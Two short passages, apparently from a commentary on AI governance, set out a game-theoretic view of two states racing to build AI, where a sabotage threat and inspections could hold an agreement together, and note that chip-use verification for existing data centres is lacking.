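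Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation, "perhaps" with carefully designed deterrence. They describe how supporters of racing see the choice facing two states, using scores that only rank the outcomes. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On these scores, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. A credible threat of sabotage could change that by making racing alone worth less than 3, so that neither state would gain by breaking an agreement first. Each would still want to race if it believed the other had already started, so the agreement would also need inspections.

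An earlier red line would come too late for existing data centres, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Governments would have to check what the chips in those centres are doing, but the laboratory employees' letter of July 2026 said the world did not yet have that kind of verification.
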